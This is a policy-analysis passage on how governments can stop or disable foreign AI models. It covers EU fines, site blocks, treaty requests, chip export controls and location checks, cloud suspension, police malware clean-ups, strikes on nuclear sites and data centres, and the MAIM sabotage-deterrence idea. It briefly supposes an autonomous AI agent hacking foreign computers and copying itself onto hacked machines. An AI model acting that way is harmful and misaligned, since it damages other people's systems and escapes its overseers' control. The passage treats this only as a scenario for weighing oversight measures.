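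The EU's AI Act makes foreign providers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in the EU, so that the European Commission has someone to deal with. Open-weight models are exempt unless the act classes them as posing systemic risk. The representative keeps documents and answers officials' questions, but the provider owes any fine.

National courts in the EU will enforce the fine against the provider's property there, including money that European customers owe it. If the provider has no property there, the Commission would have to ask a foreign court to collect the fine, and courts generally refuse to enforce another state's penalties. American courts have followed this rule for two centuries.

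Italy fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022 for collecting people's photographs from the internet, and other European regulators also fined it. The company argued that it had no place of business in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and complained that earlier penalties had not changed its conduct. The regulator also said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, a risk they can avoid by staying out of Europe.

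If a provider ignored both the fine and a Commission demand to withdraw its model, European authorities would have to resort to blocking access to it. An EU regulation on product safety checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, lets authorities order others to restrict access to a website if it poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Authorities can also act against European businesses that build the foreign model into their own products, because those businesses have property in the EU.

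### What keeps running after a block

None of the five orders stopped a service in the rest of the world. While Italians were shut out of ChatGPT, people in France could still use it. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 away from users everywhere, because the US could enforce it against Anthropic and its staff.

A national block works best when the harm depends on local people using the service. The Italian order, for instance, stopped OpenAI from collecting new data through Italians' chats. A block works less well against deepfakes, since somebody in Australia could still have used Grok to make an image of a Malaysian woman and sent it to her colleagues. It would do almost nothing against an autonomous agent that broke into Indonesian computers from servers abroad, because blocking a chatbot's website only stops Indonesians from sending it requests.

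DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so an Italian company can run one on its own machines without sending any data to China. This would avoid the Garante's privacy complaint, but blocking the website would not help a government worried about the model's abilities.

A block can still lead a company to change its service outside the blocking country if the company wants its users back. Some of the changes OpenAI made in 2023, for example, reached users outside Italy. But this takes negotiation, and the four blocks that ended lasted between 12 and 39 days. To stop a dangerous model immediately, a government needs help from the state where the model runs.

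### Asking the host state for help

The usual route is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which states help each other with criminal investigations. If an Italian prosecutor wants records from a company in California, the request goes through Italy's justice ministry to the US Department of Justice, which checks it and sends it to a federal prosecutor, who asks a judge for an order. The company then hands over the records, and the department passes them to Italy.

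A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took an average of about ten months. The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found in 2014 that response times of 6 to 24 months were normal among its members. These figures are old, and officials can speed up urgent cases, but an AI emergency would need an answer in hours. Anthropic took both Claude models offline within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter.

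The US CLOUD Act of 2018 provides a shorter route. It requires American technology companies to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, and it lets approved foreign governments send their own orders straight to those companies when investigating serious crimes. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022, and Britain made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years, almost all to intercept communications. The EU has since adopted its own rules for orders sent directly to companies. Companies normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, which is still longer than the June shutdown took.

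A bigger obstacle than speed is that all these arrangements are for obtaining evidence. They could help investigators find out who rented the servers behind an attack, but they do not oblige a company to switch off a model. Assistance treaties also commonly let the host state refuse a request that would harm its essential interests. Some forms of help require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and an AI malfunction may not involve a crime in either.

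An Italian minister would therefore do better to ask the company or the White House for help. The company could withdraw the model voluntarily. If it refused, the US government would need authority under US law to compel it, which an Italian request does not provide. The government could try another export-control letter. Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, and the bill has no procedure for a foreign government to request a shutdown.

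## Pressure through chips, cloud services and ownership

A government that cannot send police to a foreign data centre may still have power over the centre's suppliers. AI developers buy chips, rent servers and raise money across borders. The United States has the most leverage, because American companies design most advanced AI chips and own most of the cloud capacity. China has some too, through its factories, minerals and the founders of its AI companies.

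### The foreign direct product rule

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a shipment to China may never touch American soil. The foreign direct product rule brings such goods under US export law because of the technology behind them. For an advanced AI chip, it works like this:

1. The seller checks whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list.
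2. The seller checks how the factory made it. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of American technology.
3. The seller checks where it is going. The rule for advanced chips covers China and a number of other countries, and also foreign branches of companies with headquarters in China.
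4. If the chip meets all three conditions, the seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover nearly every advanced chip. Commerce cannot raid a plant in Taiwan, but it can fine the plant's owner or cut it off from American equipment and repairs. In May 2020 Commerce applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, though part of the drop came from selling one of its phone brands.

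Under American law the rule is at step one of the override scale, because it rests on a statute and published regulations. Other governments have long disputed such claims to authority abroad. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community said this violated international law, Britain and France told their companies to fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. In October 2025 China announced a similar rule for foreign products containing its rare earths, then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce.

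### Chip licences

The United States has required licences to sell its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has often changed which ones it allows. In April 2025 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to block the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In August the administration agreed to license it in return for 15% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications, so collecting that money might have been illegal.

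In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US government still considers those sales case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Chinese government had already discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, to steer them towards Chinese chips. A threat to withhold chips is much weaker if the other government doesn't want its companies to buy them.

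Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with US controls. The Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, would need US permission to service restricted machines there.

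### Location checks and remote shutdown

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would help officials find chips after they leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, but as of December 4 its leaders had not released the final text.

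The version the committee approved would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let Commerce choose among on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits would let smugglers move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

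In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 100*t* kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore within about 500 kilometres (750 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum), so it cannot be in Shanghai. Delays can make a chip look farther away but not nearer. The owner could still cheat by extracting the key, or could disconnect the chip, although a chip that stopped answering would give inspectors a reason to visit.

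The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for US government audits.

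The draft names no method that would switch a chip off, but it lets Commerce choose other methods. Researchers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless their digital licence is renewed periodically. Remote disabling has already worked on farm machinery. In 2022 Russian troops took equipment from a John Deere dealer in occupied Ukraine and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where it turned out to have been locked remotely.

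China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims that remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches and that adding them would help hackers. Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch. China also wants to promote its own chips, so the objection may have been partly a pretext, but a state has good reason to worry about hardware that a foreign government could turn off. Beijing criticized the American chip bills again in July 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. If Washington required remote disabling, the buyers it most wanted to control would have the strongest reason to buy elsewhere.

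### Cutting off cloud services

A cloud company can end a customer's service in minutes. On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court ruled.

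The EU had no direct authority over an Indian refinery, but Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe, so it had reason to be cautious about EU law. India could respond quickly because Microsoft also does business there. A smaller country might have had less influence over the company.

The other well-known case concerns Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court, although it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account. Either way, the sanctions affected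 an institution in the Netherlands, and later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

Neither case involved an AI model, but the same method would work on one. If a French developer ran its chatbot on an American company's servers, that company could stop the chatbot at once by suspending the developer's account. The developer could restart it elsewhere if it had kept a copy of the weights and could find enough chips. Washington could require the company to suspend the account if the developer were under US sanctions, but it would need a legal basis for imposing them.

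### Reactions abroad to the June order

The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 cut off allies along with everyone else. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on transatlantic relations, wrote that the order had angered Europeans and shown allied governments that building on American models "leaves them at the mercy of a dependency". It also argued that Chinese models with fewer guardrails would probably match Fable 5 within months and would not be subject to American export controls.

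Competitors responded within days. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but frontier models take much longer than a few days to train, so work on the models must have been well under way before the order.

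The move towards Chinese models also began earlier. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often care about price, so these figures are weak evidence about hospitals or ministries. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built national models on Qwen, which neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw. The June order may therefore have made the next one less effective, though it's too early to measure by how much.

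### Nexperia

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows what can happen when a government takes control of a company whose factories are in two countries. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen and it makes many of its silicon wafers in Hamburg, but it cuts and packages about 70% of its chips in China, mostly in Dongguan. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019.

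In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid the same restrictions. On September 29 the United States extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm.

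The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. His order left Wingtech's ownership in place but let him block or reverse Nexperia's major decisions for a year. The ministry cited serious management failures and a risk that technology and production would leave Europe, and denied that Washington had prompted the timing. Separately, Nexperia's European managers asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to remove Zhang. The court suspended him and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

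China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia's Chinese unit told employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending the unit wafers. Carmakers had few chips in stock and could not quickly approve replacements. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, Bosch reduced working hours at German factories, and Volkswagen warned of stoppages.

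After President Trump met President Xi on October 30, the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year and China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. The order probably belongs at step two of the override scale, because he used a law about the supply of goods to control how a company was run. It also set off the kind of shortage the law was meant to prevent.

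The court's measures stayed in force, and the dispute has since turned into lawsuits in both countries:

- On September 1, 2026, Wingtech announced that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026).
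- In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit for an estimated $2 billion, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports. A Dutch court also granted it an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU.
- On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper.

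The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to split the company, although Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese business, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year.

An AI company with staff and servers in two countries could split as Nexperia did. It might be harder to control, because each side could keep a full copy of the weights, whereas Nexperia's two halves depended on each other for wafers and packaging.

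### Manus and Chinese control over AI sales

China can also prevent foreigners from buying AI companies with Chinese roots. Butterfly Effect, which makes Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, began in China in 2022. It raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore in 2025. The move helped it avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion, but China blocked the deal.

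In the spring of 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta on national security grounds to undo its purchase of Manus. By June 12 Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus announced its return to independence and said it would delete data that certain users had generated since the purchase. Other users could carry on as before, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

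Neither Meta nor Manus had its headquarters in China, but Meta may have complied with China's order because it earned about $18 billion from advertisers based there in 2024, roughly nine times what it had paid for Manus. The order changed who owned the AI system but left it running. In 2020, China had instead used export controls, adding recommendation algorithms to its control list as the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

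### Smuggled and stockpiled chips

Controls on new sales don't affect the chips a country already has. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a type Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Huawei also stockpiled chips and parts, including some that TSMC made for another company without knowing they would end up in Huawei products.

Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even if all 140,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would equal about an eighth of the computing capacity that Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*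 (2026), which cites NBC.

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had denied that the company's chips were reaching China. On December 1 he acknowledged under oath that some had reached it, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Lawmakers were asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia chips. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted them. Two days later, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked at a Senate hearing why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

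Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month on its own initiative and never received an "is informed" letter about the company. If so, Commerce did not issue a letter to block a suspected smuggling route, though it used one against Anthropic within a day of Amazon's complaint. Commerce had the authority to issue one over Megaspeed, and its legal ground was firmer there because nobody disputes that a chip is an export.

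### Effects on training

Chip controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls don't account for the whole gap, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban and had never been money. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent faults.

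Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired, because the gap narrowed during three years of restrictions and Chinese companies learned to build cheaper models. Their argument depends on what would have happened without the controls. A Chinese laboratory that could train cheaply and also buy unlimited Nvidia chips might have caught up sooner. Still, a delay of several months is small for controls this broad, and it shrinks as Huawei's chips improve.

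### Effects on running models

A shortage of chips limits how many people can use a model at once. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for several weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers, though the immediate cause was a sudden rush of users. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing power and left little for research. A shortage of chips for running models can therefore slow training too. But developers can run a finished model on weaker chips than they need to train one, and DeepSeek used Huawei's chips to run its models after failing to train on them.

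No refusal of a chip licence is known to have shut down a model that was already running, and a blockade would not do so soon because chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9% of the number of chips. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years without replacements.

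Suspending cloud service is the only existing measure here that could stop a running model the same day, and it works only if the model is on servers whose owner will obey. Chips with a remote off switch could also do this, but no government requires them yet. If a Chinese model runs in a Chinese company's own data centre, the United States can delay the next version or make it more expensive, but it has no supplier it could order to turn off the current one.

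## Acting against computers in another country by hacking or force

If no supplier can switch off a foreign system and its host government refuses to, a state can still break into the machines or destroy them. Police forces have removed malicious software from computers in many countries, mostly with those governments' agreement. States that sabotaged or bombed another country's nuclear programme acted without its agreement and either kept quiet or claimed self-defence.

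### Police hacking

A US federal judge can usually authorise a search only within the judge's own district. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has made exceptions for remote searches. A judge can issue a warrant for computers outside the district if someone has used technology to hide the computers' location. In a hacking investigation, one warrant can also cover damaged computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but can do so after the search.

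The FBI uses such warrants to clean victims' computers without asking first. In the case of PlugX, spying software that Chinese state-backed hackers had installed, the FBI argued that early publicity would let the hackers alter the software and do more damage, according to The Stack. French police and the security company Sekoia.io led that operation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Police in several countries had earlier broken up Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign officers replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a police file, which infected computers elsewhere then downloaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts Volt Typhoon Cyber Espionage Campaign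 Through Router Disruption* covers a purely American clean-up of routers that another Chinese group had hijacked.

| Operation | Machines | Countries | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | About 1.6 million infected worldwide, over 45,000 of them in the US | US, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, with help from Lithuania, Sweden and Ukraine | Police acted on servers in their own countries; most owners knew nothing | Infected computers lost contact with the criminals, but Emotet returned that November |
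| Volt Typhoon, December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | US | US court order; owners received notice afterwards | The FBI removed the malware, but a restart without further protection left a router open to reinfection |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | France, the US and other partners | Nine US warrants; owners received notice afterwards | The FBI deleted the malware |

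The American warrants in the PlugX case covered only computers in the United States. A US judge cannot consent on behalf of another country, but the FBI has sometimes searched computers abroad without that country's consent. In 2000 its agents downloaded files from servers in Russia that belonged to two hackers they had lured to Seattle. An American court admitted the evidence, and Russia's security service charged one of the agents with hacking. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant from Virginia to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries, whose users had visited a hidden child-abuse website. The agents could not have asked the foreign governments in advance, because they did not know where the computers were.

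An AI agent that copied itself onto hacked American computers would closely resemble Emotet, and Rule 41 would probably cover a clean-up. The agent could be harder to remove, because Emotet depended on servers that the police could take over, and an agent might not need such servers. Rule 41's provision on damaged computers would not help against a copy that somebody was running willingly. The rule's text mentions searching, seizing and copying data but not deleting it, so clean-ups under it are arguably at step two of the override scale, though judges have repeatedly approved them.

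### Sabotage and strikes on nuclear sites

Governments have attacked foreign nuclear programmes several times, and these attacks are the best available evidence of what sabotage achieves. In late 2009 and early 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it or offered a legal justification. American officials privately estimated that the worm had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Outside experts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet also escaped from Natanz and infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.

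On June 7, 1981, an Israeli air raid destroyed the nearly finished Osirak reactor in Iraq. Israel openly defended the raid as self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487. Iraq never got the reactor working, but it started a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to build one.

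On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. The United States joined in on June 22 with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, collected the early estimates of the delay:

- The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was "maybe a few months".
- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), expected Iran to be able to resume enrichment within months.
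- The Pentagon put it at one to two years.
- Israel's atomic energy commission claimed "many years".

Before the strikes, US intelligence analysts believed that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they put the time at nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. That estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two more months of war, partly because the later American attacks concentrated on conventional targets. The strikes therefore seem to have delayed a bomb by about six months, a smaller effect than President Trump claimed when he insisted that they had "obliterated" the programme. The killing of scientists may also have done damage that is harder to measure.

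The bombing also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the inspectors cannot account for some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

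Israel and the United States both justified their attacks as self-defence. In a letter circulated by Danon (2025), *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Israel's foreign minister called the operation a last resort against an imminent threat and "the last window of opportunity" to stop an Iranian bomb. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) claimed collective self-defence, the right to help another state defend itself, so the American claim depends on Israel's. Davenport notes that neither government presented intelligence showing that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran called the American strikes aggression. Its complaint cited the Osirak resolution, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

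The two governments attacked again on February 28, 2026. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) gave several reasons, including Iran's efforts to rebuild the nuclear programme that the earlier strikes were supposed to have eliminated.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, 2026, its drones hit two of Amazon's AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* cautions that the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else.

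People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Another disruption in April took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but TechSpot could not confirm this (*Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

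Tech Policy Press reports that Iranian state media called the data centres legitimate targets because the US military uses AI systems hosted on AWS, including Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The laws of war allow an attack on an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The particular building must serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough. Just Security found no public evidence that these buildings did, and notes that the United States generally keeps military cloud data on its own territory or bases. The strikes were illegal if Iran was only guessing that the buildings served the military.

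The Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Bahrain and its neighbours in Resolution 2817, according to a Bahraini letter described by GDN Online. No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted any military AI system. The strikes showed that a few drones can disable a large data centre for months, and that customers with copies elsewhere can keep operating.

### What international law allows

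Suppose an AI system on servers in Country B is breaking into hospital networks in Country A. Patients have died, and B has refused A's request to shut the system down. A's police cannot legally enforce the law in B without B's consent, so A's government has to look for a justification in international law.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and a missile strike on another state's data centre would plainly be force. Hacking can count as well if it causes physical destruction. The *Tallinn Manual*, a leading study of the law on cyber operations, concludes that Stuxnet was a use of force. A hack that only switched off the servers probably would not count. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States and China, where most frontier models are built, can each veto a resolution.

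Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The deaths in A's hospitals might count as one if their scale matched that of a military attack. But B's government did not launch the attack, and the company running the system may not have intended it. The United States and some other governments claim a right to strike armed groups in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. A could try to extend that disputed argument to an AI system, but no state has done so.

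The claim would be weaker still if nobody had been hurt and B was only training a model that A feared. Under a test dating from a British raid on the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, the need to act must leave "no moment for deliberation". Israel used a looser test in 2025, treating a threat as imminent because waiting might make it impossible to stop. If other states accepted that reasoning, any government could justify bombing a rival's laboratory shortly before an expected breakthrough. Under the stricter test, the attack on Osirak and the June 2025 strikes were illegal and belong at step four of the override scale. Someone who accepts the looser test would put the 2025 strikes at step two.

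The rule of **non-intervention** would prohibit A from hacking B to force it to adopt a different AI policy. It is a weaker objection to a hack that only ends the attacks on A's hospitals, since B has no right to decide what happens in those hospitals. Governments disagree about whether an intrusion that falls short of coercion is illegal in itself. France says it can violate sovereignty, while Britain has denied that there is a separate rule against violating sovereignty.

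A state that is the victim of an illegal act may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal but do not involve force. A would first have to identify a breach by B. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A could argue that B broke this duty by refusing to act. Iran has used a similar principle against Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait for allowing attacks from their soil, according to Eghtesad Online (2026).

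A could then temporarily disable the servers. It would normally have to warn B first, except in an emergency. The response would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and A would have to stop once B complied. This legal case is open to challenge because some governments doubt that the duty binds states in cyberspace.

**Necessity.** A state can plead necessity to excuse an otherwise illegal act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea is available even if B has done nothing wrong. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state, and a state that helped to create the danger cannot use the plea. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck outside its own waters to burn off the oil, and nobody protested.

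Necessity might excuse a brief intrusion into B's servers, but not one that cut power to B's hospitals. If one of A's companies had built the system, B could argue that A had contributed to the danger. Most lawyers also think that necessity cannot excuse the use of force against another state.

A's best legal option is therefore a narrow, temporary hack after a warning. This would work only if A could get into the servers and no other copies were running. If it failed, A would have to choose between tolerating the attacks and making a doubtful claim of self-defence, as governments have often done. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) describes the legal framework as already fraying.

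### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's effort to build superintelligence before it succeeds. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. A state might fear that its rival would use such a system to dominate it, or would lose control of the system. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

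Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threats would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. If each side believed that the other would act, neither would rush to build superintelligence. The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds.

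A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival would compare the loss it expects to avoid with the cost it expects to pay. Let *p* be the rival's chance of success if nobody interferes, *s* its chance after sabotage, and *L* the government's loss if the rival succeeds. Let *C* be the direct cost of the operation, *r* the chance of retaliation, and *R* the loss from retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if

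(*p* − *s*) × *L* > *C* + *r* × *R*

The figures below are purely illustrative. They set the loss from a rival's success at 1,000 units and the loss from retaliation at 400.

| | Covert hack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of success without sabotage | 20% | 20% |
| Rival's chance of success after sabotage | 12% | 8% |
| Expected loss avoided | 80 | 120 |
| Direct cost | 5 | 20 |
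| Chance of retaliation | 10% | 50% |
| Expected total cost | 45 | 220 |
| Net result | +35 | −100 |

The missile strike does more damage to the project, but the risk of retaliation makes it a bad choice. It becomes worthwhile if the government thinks the rival has a 60% chance of success and expects missiles to cut that chance to 20%. The strike then prevents an expected loss of 400 and causes one of 220. A frightened government could therefore attack because of a mistaken estimate.

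The calculation also depends on how long the sabotage delays the rival. If the rival can rebuild in a year, its chance of success soon recovers, unless the two sides use the time to reach an agreement. The attacks on Iran set the country back by months, and the United States and Israel were at war with it again within a year.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

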